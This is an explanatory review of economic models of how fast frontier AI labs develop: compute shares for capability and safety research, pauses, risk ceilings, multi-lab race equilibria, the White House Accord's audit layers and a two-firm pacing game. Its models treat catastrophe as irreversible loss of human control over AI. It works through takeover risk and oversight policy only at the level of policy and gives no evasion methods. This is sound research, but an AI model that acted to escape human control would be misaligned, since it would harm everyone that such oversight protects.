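Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests versions of all four options on a single lab. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the research share, the fraction of K that goes to making models more capable. The research elasticity, ε, measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. The function φ(F) represents AI's help with research, which grows as models improve.

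| Value in the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed | A judgment in the AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Compute doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Research elasticity is one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed | Assumed |
| With the same compute, research is 10 times as fast at the end as at the start | Assumed |
| At full speed, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers | Assumed |

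None of these values was estimated from data, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares some of them with Anthropic's reported figures. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, which Gan calls a fast case. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of that spending, so a real lab could spend well over 50% of its compute budget on research.

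Compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better models speed it up another tenfold, so by the end research is 28 times as fast as at the start. Capability therefore takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point and only 2.9 months to cover the rest.

### From a smaller share to a later arrival

The same equation shows how much a lower research share delays the end of the takeoff period. If compute grows at rate G, then (xK)^ε grows at rate γ = εG. With these values, it doubles every 12 months. Dividing both sides by φ(F) gives

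dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × e^(γt) dt.

Adding up the left side from F = 0 to F = 1 gives a total that depends only on the technology. It is the same for a fast lab and a slow one. Adding up the right side until the arrival date, T, gives (xK₀)^ε × (e^(γT) − 1)/γ. Setting this equal to the same expression for a lab at full speed, with research share x₀ and arrival date T₀, leads to

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

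At full speed, T₀ is 18 months and e^(γT₀) is 2^(18/12), or 2.83. If the research share falls from 50% to 25%, the right side becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and arrival moves to month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. If the share falls to 5%, the right side becomes 1 + 3.16 × 1.83 = 6.78, and arrival moves to about month 33, a delay of about 15 months. If compute did not grow and the full-speed takeoff still took 18 months, the same cuts would cause delays of 7.5 and 39 months.

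The effect of the cut fades because total compute keeps growing. After 20 months, 5% of the lab's compute is as much as 50% was at the start. The right side of the formula is always less than (x₀/x)^ε × e^(γT₀), so the delay cannot exceed the time in which total compute grows by the factor of the cut. This limit is 6 months for a halved share and 20 months for a tenfold cut, regardless of the length of the takeoff period or the research elasticity. A permanent limit on the research share therefore behaves like a one-off delay, and a leader with a long enough lead could stay ahead despite it.

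The elasticity does affect how close the delay comes to that limit. A tenfold cut causes a delay of 9.5 months if the elasticity is one quarter and 19 months if it is one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence for a low value. It catalogues 36 improvements in training methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute that each took to develop. The analysis suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. But the compute required for the more compute-hungry innovations has doubled each year, so a cap may matter more in future than past discoveries suggest.

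A rule that slowed the growth of total compute would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a model in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute. In one example, which uses OpenAI's own compute forecast, the paper projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years late. The model excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so it probably overstates the delay if AI can speed up its own development without more chips.

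The arrival formula gives shorter delays than some of the proposals suggest. A 15% cap would cause a 7.4-month delay for a lab that starts the takeoff period with a 50% research share. If the lab starts at 66%, as in an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the delay would be 9.3 months, with an upper limit of 12.8. The paper's estimate of a one-year delay is plausible if the cap starts well before AI automates coding, since the delay then has longer to build up.

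The minimum shares leave 5% of compute for capability research, but the AI Futures Project assumes in its own modelling that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. An effective share of 10% moves arrival from month 33 to month 28. Imperfect audits could also bring arrival forward. Dean and Larsen think strong measures could limit the error in verified disclosures to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a lab with a 5% limit could secretly use 11% and finish five and a half months earlier than the rule intended.

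### Where each rule puts the delay

Growing compute also makes it easier for a lab to resume after a wait. Suppose a lab stops capability research for τ months and then follows its original path. At stage u of that path, it needs the research compute it would have used without the wait, which it can supply with a smaller share:

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u).

Because total compute quadruples each year, a lab that cuts research from 50% to 12.5% of its compute has as much research compute as it would have had a year earlier at the full share. It can therefore do the same research and reach every milestone exactly a year late, which Gan calls the replay identity. The lab can use the freed 37.5% of its compute for other work.

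If a lab instead returned to a 50% share after a one-year pause at the start, the pause would delay the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months, because the lab would resume with four times the compute and cross the whole range in just over 11 months.

The table shows how long the lab spends in each half of the capability range under several rules, calculated from Gan's equations. Any initial pause counts toward the first half.

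| Rule | First half, in months | Second half, in months | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Research share of 25% | 18.8 | 3.3 | 22.1 |
| Research share of 5% | 29.2 | 4.0 | 33.1 |
| Research only with models nine months old | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |
| One-year pause, then a 50% research share | 21.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
| One-year pause, then a replay with 12.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 | 30.0 |

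A constant limit on the research share causes nearly all of its delay early. With a 5% share, 14 of the 15 extra months come before capability reaches the halfway point. The age limit adds less time overall but more of it late. At first, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one, so the rule hardly slows research. Later, when models improve quickly, being nine months behind is a large handicap. The AI Futures Project's own modelling shows the same pattern.

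With a risk cap, even more of the delay could come late, because the cap does not affect the lab until the danger reaches the limit. In the version Gan simulates, this happens in month 13, when capability is about a third of the way up the scale.

The AI Futures Project prefers late delay. It argues that going too fast is most dangerous near the end, and that extra months are worth more when capable AI systems can help with safety research. Early delay has an advantage too, since anything researchers learn early can make every later model safer.

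### What an extra month does to the risk

Gan's model of danger, which covers irreversible loss of human control over AI, has three parts. State hazard comes from keeping a model in operation at its current level of capability. It accumulates with every month the lab spends at that level. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. Safety knowledge, S, is a stock that research builds up, and it reduces both dangers in the same proportion:

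hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would add months of state hazard and leave the total step hazard unchanged. A constant cut in the research share therefore reduces risk only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure to the state hazard.

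Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan infers a figure from the AI Futures Project's example. In that example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under a well-run risk cap. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stands still and safety research keeps its usual 5% share. To match those figures, a month of such research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share from 5% to all of the lab's compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

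Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability range. At full speed, the lab crosses that half in its last three months. The hazard rises from about 0.5% a month at the start to a rate of 1.2 a month at the end. That final rate, sustained for a month, would give a 70% chance of catastrophe.

These assumptions make an early pause valuable. The hazard over the full-speed takeoff totals 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause at the start adds enough knowledge to remove about 0.119 of that total, while running the weak initial model during the pause adds only 0.002. A later pause helps less because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the model that the lab has to keep running is more dangerous. By month 16, another month of waiting at the usual safety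 share does more harm than good.

The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under rules that Gan adjusted so that no milestone arrives more than a year late. The last rule moves compute from customers to safety and causes no delay. At full speed, the chance is 75% in every column.

| Rule | Central case | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research grows three times as productive by the end |
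|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | 10% |
| Age limit on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% |
| Safety minimum, with no delay | 46% | 68% | 39% |

In the central case, the rules that move compute into safety research early do best. Minimum shares for safety research and a pause with extra safety work both bring the risk to 20% or below. A pause that shifts the compute to customers uses up the same lead and barely helps, so the amount of safety work matters as much as the delay.

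The ceiling does poorly in the central case partly because the simulated lab runs at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay there. The lab spends most of the extra year with powerful models and the hazard at the maximum the rule allows. If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, as the AI Futures Project expects, those late months are worth far more and the ceiling is the best rule in the table. Whether early or late delay is better therefore depends largely on how much model improvements help safety research.

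But better research late in the takeoff period does not by itself justify waiting to pause. Gan compares start dates for a one-year pause followed by a replay and finds that the beginning of the takeoff period is still best, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best date moves to month 9 only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for the strongest models. Even then, waiting reduces the risk only from 30% to 27%.

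Under the no-delay rule, a lab could become safer without losing any of its lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would lose about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period. Whether capability research should also give up compute depends on whether the lab can hand its research compute to customers once that period ends. If it can, finishing later hurts customers more, so the safety compute should come from their share. If it cannot, a delay hurts them little, and capability research should contribute too.

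### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A regulator might want to promise the public that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that the country will not fall too far behind. Gan examines whether a lab can keep both promises. The ceiling is a combined hazard of 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The limit on delay is 12 months for any milestone, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

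The two promises conflict because safety knowledge takes time to build. Without it, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the lab's compute, so the research would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 12 more than the 18 needed at full speed.

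If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted value, the required learning would take more than 30 months even if the lab did nothing else. No schedule of pauses or limits could then meet both the ceiling and the deadline, so the regulator would have to give up one of them.

A lab also has to spend some compute on capability research, so productivity at 57% of the fitted value is not quite enough to guarantee success. In Gan's solution, the lab spends all its compute on safety for 12 months. Over the next 18 months it follows the full-speed path, using 12.5% of its compute for capability research and 87.5% for safety. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

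At 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe in the central case, compared with 75% at full speed. With the fitted productivity, the chance falls to 2%. The simple ceiling in the table meets the same limit on monthly risk with the same one-year delay, but leaves a 65% chance of catastrophe. Meeting a monthly limit guarantees very little about total risk, because a lab that stayed exactly at this limit for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

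Customers receive no services until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of those services over five years. The loss is only 13% because compute and model quality keep growing, so most of the five-year value comes near the end.

Going 30 months without customers is hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that compute keeps doubling regardless of the rule. Labs buy chips partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors who expect such revenue. If losing that money slowed the growth of compute, the replay would need a larger share of compute for research, leaving less for safety. To keep compute doubling, someone, presumably a government, would have to pay for the chips in the meantime.

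A regulator who can rule out safety research productivity below the fitted value can use a less drastic version. The lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose 4% of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The risk is 8% instead of 2%, because this policy leaves no margin for safety research being less productive than expected.

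### How much depends on the productivity of safety research?

When safety research is less productive, a ceiling causes a longer delay because the lab must wait until it has learned enough. Gan's simple ceiling delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 33 months at half that productivity, and 76 months at a quarter. Fixing compute shares causes the same delay however productive safety research is, but it leaves more risk when that research is weak. A government that fears losing its lead might prefer fixed shares, while one that cares most about the danger at any given moment might prefer the ceiling.

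If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could be harmful. Minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points and the age limit would raise it by about 17, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models. A one-year pause at the start would lower the chance by about 5 points, because the lab would resume with more compute and pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit assumes that doubling the speed of progress doesn't increase the total step hazard. If sudden jumps are especially dangerous, a burst of progress after a pause could increase the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project has this concern about compute that builds up unused during an international agreement.

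The results also depend on how much early safety knowledge stays useful later. If half of all safety knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff period, learning first would have both promised effects only if the productivity of safety research were slightly higher than its fitted value.

Other assumptions matter less for whether the promises are compatible. With a 36-month takeoff, learning first requires productivity of 59% of the fitted value instead of 69%, although the cost to customers over five years rises from 13% to 43%. The required productivity doesn't change if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, provided the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the 75% figure, which is well above the medians of 5–10% that surveys of AI researchers give for this kind of outcome.

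The members of the AI Futures Project, whose judgments supplied the fitted value, are less hopeful about what a year can achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead allows without international coordination. Gan's numbers support this at the usual 5% safety share. With compute held constant, a pause at the start would have to last almost four years to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5%. The much lower risk after a one-year delay comes from moving nearly all of a lab's compute into safety research and assuming that this would make researchers learn 2.6 to 2.7 times as fast.

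## Three competing labs under one common rule

If finishing a year later would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to below 10%, a lab would have a strong reason to slow down, since a catastrophe would destroy the lab too. Competition weakens that reason. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan puts three identical labs into the same takeoff model and works out how fast each would choose to go.

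Each lab runs its own models on its own growing stock of compute. It picks one research share at the start and keeps it, always spends 5% on safety, and gives the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing. Otherwise each lab keeps the value of its business, B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, Π, for leading the market. A lab's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

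H is the average of the three labs' cumulative hazards, so e^(−H) is the chance that they all get through the takeoff period. T is the month in which the lab finishes, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize.

A lab that finishes early is more likely to win the prize but isn't certain to, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals, who finish at the same time, wins 55% of the time.

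### What a month's delay costs a lab

Suppose each lab's business is worth $100 billion and the prize is worth $300 billion, the same ratio as in Gan's baseline. If there is no catastrophe, three labs that are level in the race can each expect $200 billion.

If one lab slows down enough to finish a month later, its chance of the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. That lowers its expected payoff by $5 billion, or 2.5%, and waiting a month for the money lowers it by another 0.25%. But the delay also makes a catastrophe less likely. When labs put half their compute into research, a month's delay lowers the delayed lab's cumulative hazard by 0.083 and the average over the three labs by a third of that, which raises the lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. The gain and the losses cancel, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

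If all three labs finish a month later, the average falls by the full 0.083 and each lab's odds of winning the prize stay the same. Each lab then gains about 8.3% and loses 0.25%, so all three would like to slow down together, even though none of them will do it alone.

As the labs slow, each extra month is worth less, because less danger remains for new safety knowledge to remove. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profit would slow them until another month was worth only the 0.25% that waiting costs. At that point, the research share is 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8% instead of 75%.

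Even at a research share of 0.06%, the labs' research eventually uses more compute than they owned in total at the start, because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months for almost six years, growing nearly 3,000-fold. Compute might not grow that much, and few governments would accept a delay of more than four years while a foreign rival kept going. Limiting the delay to 12 months gives a more realistic estimate of what a common rule could achieve in one country. With that limit, the best common research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

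### Separating the two forces

Two things make a lab go faster than the common rule would allow. The first is the hazard externality. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. The second is the contest for the prize, in which any improvement in one lab's odds lowers its rivals' odds.

Gan measures both by how much the hazard would have to fall for a lab to accept another month of delay, then removes them from the model one at a time.

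| Forces at work | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard externality and contest | 0.083 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

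The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A month's head start improves a lab's odds by an amount worth 2.5% of its payoff. A lab that counts all of its own hazard would give that up for a hazard cut of 0.025, but a lab that counts only a third needs a cut three times as large. Removing either force first therefore also removes their joint effect. Neither force alone can explain a 50% research share, and a policy that removed either one would slow the labs a great deal.

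The contest accounts for a large share partly because of how Gan fits the model. Gan assumes a 50% research share and chooses κ so that racing labs pick exactly that share. Anything that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain is therefore attributed to the contest. Real labs may also race because they need revenue, because they fear China, or because their leaders don't believe the risk is anywhere near 75%, and these motives would all be counted in the fit as effects of the prize.

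The results depend heavily on the level of risk. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the probability that Samotsvety forecasters gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then sets the research share at 0.72%, which stretches the takeoff period to about 48 months and lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger factor.

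In the 25% case, the fitted κ is so low that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12. That seems too small for an industry in which executives say they must not fall behind. If a head start increases the odds by more than this, labs facing a 25% risk would put more than half their compute into research.

If the risk is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50% share, even without a contest. By the same arithmetic, if the risk is below about 4%, even a common rule designed for the labs' joint profit would not keep them under 50%. The 5–10% risk typical of surveys is therefore low enough to explain the race without a prize. The public might still want a slower pace at those levels of risk, because the labs' payoffs leave out everyone else's losses.

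### One lab's restraint

If one lab adopted the 0.06% research share by itself and its rivals did not react, the average hazard would fall by almost a third. The chance of catastrophe would drop only from 75% to about 61%, because the other two labs, still at full speed, could destroy everyone.

In Gan's calculation, the rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The rivals slow down because the restrained lab is no longer a serious competitor, which leaves each of them with one rival to beat instead of two. Milder restraint achieves about the same share of the full reduction. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same.

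The dollar figures above also let us calculate what each lab stands to gain or lose once the risk of catastrophe is included.

| | Restrained lab or labs | Racing lab or labs |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | $48 billion |
| One at 0.06%, two respond by racing at 35% | $38 billion | about $100 billion |
| All three at 0.06% | $159 billion | – |
| Two at 0.06%, one races at 50% | $54 billion | $224 billion |

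If one lab holds back, its rivals' expected payoff doubles, while its own falls by a fifth and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. If all three hold back, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times what it would be in the race, but any one of them could gain $65 billion more by returning to full speed. A voluntary pledge to hold back would therefore not last in this model.

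Rivals might speed up when one lab slows down. Gan shows that, for small amounts of restraint, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times the value of one lab's business, and race harder if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value. A lab that slows down hoping others will follow is therefore relying on a ratio that nobody has measured.

### More safety research, faster labs

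A regulator might require every lab to spend more on safety without limiting speed. Gan raises each lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, which makes safety knowledge accumulate about 1.6 times as fast. If the labs kept their research shares at 50%, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's equations would be about 46%. But the labs respond by raising their research shares to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share lowers the risk to 4.1%.

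The labs speed up because safer models make delay less valuable to them. When more knowledge accumulates every month, less hazard remains for an extra month to remove, but a head start is worth as much as before. Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk at a 50% research share would fall from 75% to 63%, but racing labs would move to a 61% share, and the risk would be 66%.

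This probably overstates how far real labs would go. Labs that use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for research have none left to serve customers. The model doesn't penalize them for this because their payoffs leave out revenue from services, but real labs need that revenue. Real labs' response might leave the risk between 46% and 53.6%, so the requirement would still be well worth having, although it wouldn't slow anyone down.

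### Fewer rivals or shared findings

The number of labs affects how hard each one races, as it did when firms divided a fixed pool of resources, but here every new lab brings its own compute. Two labs choose a research share of 11% and face a 53% risk. Four or five labs choose the maximum share of 95% and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share. If every new lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

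Making the market less sensitive to head starts also has a large effect. With κ at half its baseline value, the labs choose about 8% research and the risk falls to 49%, almost as low as under the common rule with a 12-month limit.

Open source goes furthest in this direction. If every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, all three work from one shared frontier. A lab's research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so it can't get ahead. The hazard externality also disappears. When frontiers are separate, a lab gets the whole benefit of its own earlier finish but bears a third of the added hazard. On a shared frontier, its research brings the common finish forward by only a third as much, so the benefit and the harm shrink together. The labs slow to the 0.06% share without any rule.

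Gan presents this as an ideal case and lists three ways real releases fall short of it: they come with a lag, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. Even a short lag matters. DeepSeek needed four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and at κ = 0.075 a four-month head start multiplies a lab's odds by 1.35. The model also covers only the danger of losing control over AI, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to cause harm on purpose.

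### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

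The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
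- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord allows that governments might later turn these steps into law, but for now it creates no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding".

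Deadlines were announced in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the deadlines limits the speed of development.

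Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in the model. A lab's decision depends on how much of the hazard it takes into account, how much it discounts the future and how much a head start improves its odds, and an audit of safety controls changes none of these. The accord could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more or better safety research. The 25% safety share gives a rough idea of how much this could reduce risk, but that share is far more than the accord requires. Even if the law made the four layers compulsory, each lab could still choose its speed.

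The model may omit one way the accord could slow development. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find. If those fixes held up the next training run, audits would cause recurring delays. But each company's board would decide how long to wait, and a company that waited longer than its rivals would be in the same position as the lone restrained lab.

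If a limit on speed ever existed, outside auditors could also help enforce it by checking how each lab uses its compute. The accord doesn't include such checks. Amodei, who had called that month for companies to slow down, told reporters at the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

A common rule that the companies wrote themselves could conflict with competition law. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to develop more slowly would raise much greater ones. The rule would give customers more compute at first but make them wait longer for better models. Because the race model doesn't include prices or customer demand, it cannot show whether customers would gain overall.

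### Where the fit fails

If takeoff is much shorter than Gan assumes, lasting less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50% research share the equilibrium. In an 18-month takeoff, at a 50% research share, another month of delay reduces hazard by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and increases it by 0.026 through longer exposure to dangerous models. A nine-month takeoff has the same total danger in half the time, so the increase from exposure rises to 0.064, while the reduction from safety knowledge barely changes. A lab whose rivals chose 50% would then do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible than by choosing 50% too.

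This is a serious gap, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at 95%, with a risk of 77–79%. Racing is still far more dangerous than a common rule in this case, but the 50% starting point no longer holds. Longer takeoffs are less of a problem. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, a common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%.

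When safety research is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the labs race at 95% and the risk reaches 89%. When it is half as productive, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same share. If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

The labs are also identical, and each fixes its research share for the whole takeoff period. A lab can't speed up after falling behind or ease off once it is safely ahead. It also can't punish a rival for breaking a pledge, which is partly why pledges fail in the model.

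## Two firms that can pause or race at any moment

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can see what each other is doing and change speed at any moment. Unlike the labs in Gan's race, these firms can respond when their rival speeds up, and under some conditions they keep each other to a safe pace without a regulator.

A firm's capability grows at speed one at full speed and zero during a pause. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold. Both firms are in danger when the more capable one is above the threshold, and only then. The firms do no safety work themselves, and the threshold rises whatever they do. Unlike real labs, both firms know exactly where it is.

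### Where the compounding is

In this model, capability grows linearly and profit compounds, with firm 1 earning exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Profits grow at a rate of α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both match the threshold's speed.

For example, suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, full speed adds one unit of capability a year, and the firms discount the future at 30% a year. One more unit then raises a firm's own profits by 49% and cuts its rival's by 18%. Profits grow by about 22% a year if both firms race and 11% if both keep to the threshold.

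Reading A as the logarithm of capability allows a comparison with models in which capability itself doubles. If capability doubles every six months at full speed, one unit of A is a fourfold increase. A short pause then leaves the firm a fixed number of months behind, like any one-off delay.

The same translation makes the safety assumption look optimistic. With g at 0.5, the level of capability that researchers can handle safely doubles every year indefinitely. If that level rose by equal absolute steps instead, g would fall towards zero on the logarithmic scale, and a firm keeping to the threshold would eventually have to almost stop. The translation doesn't work for growth faster than exponential, because top speed in this model never rises, however capable the AI becomes.

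### Racing, pacing and three levels of danger

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed from every position. In the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on where it stands:

- Firms that are level at the threshold move at speed g and face no danger.
- Firms that are level below the threshold race up to it.
- Firms that are level and slightly above it pause until it catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race forever.
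- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A leader may slow down or pause to let its rival catch up, sometimes after racing a little further first.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, and the firms start level on it. Per dollar of current annual profit, the two profiles are worth

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)  pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)),

where r is the discount rate. Pacing is worth more when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth a firm gives up when both slow down.

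A firm gives up more by slowing down if its rival won't do the same. A leader at the threshold can avoid all danger by slowing to speed g, at least until its rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival always races, the leader therefore slows only if λ > (1 − g)α.

In the example, these two cutoffs are 10% and 20% a year, or about 0.8% and 1.7% a month. The table gives the value of a firm that now earns $10 billion a year. The last column assumes a lead so long that the rival never catches up.

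| Hazard a year | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows, rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $66.7 billion | $50 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 15% | $40 billion | $50 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 25% | $28.6 billion | $50 billion | $33.3 billion |

At 5%, the firms race, and they would race even if they could sign a binding agreement, because racing makes both richer. At 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 25%, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leader would rather slow down than keep racing.

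That last result depends on one firm being ahead. A firm exactly level with a racing rival gains nothing by slowing down, however high the hazard, because the rival carries on above the threshold and the danger remains. The racing profile is ruled out because it requires firms to race from every position, including ones where a firm with a lead would do better to slow down.

Real danger would presumably grow with distance from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by replacing the rising hazard with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race worth the same to the firms. The same two cutoffs then apply. The effective hazard is a weighted average of the hazards along the race, and patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. Patience therefore favours pacing when the hazard rises, but it doesn't move either cutoff when the hazard is constant.

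### What holds the firms back

The firms can keep pacing without a regulator because a firm that speeds up can't keep the benefit. Suppose both firms pace until one speeds up, after which both race forever. At a 15% hazard, the firm that speeds up ends up with $40 billion instead of $50 billion. The threat to race forever is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. This arrangement works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

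Racing is self-enforcing in the same way. Suppose a leader at the threshold is half a year ahead, again with a 15% hazard. If it slows to speed g, its rival catches up after a year. The leader is worth $45.7 billion if both firms then pace, $38.3 billion if both then race, and $40 billion if it never slows. It therefore gains from slowing only if it expects its rival to pace once they are level.

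Executives have described much the same position. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about supporting a pause that all his competitors joined. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

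Firms can also lose the chance to cooperate. At a 15% hazard, two level firms will pause only if the threshold is no more than about six months of full-speed progress away. If it is further, the pause would last more than a year, with the danger continuing throughout, so both would rather race. Firms that start at the threshold and race move out of this range after about a year.

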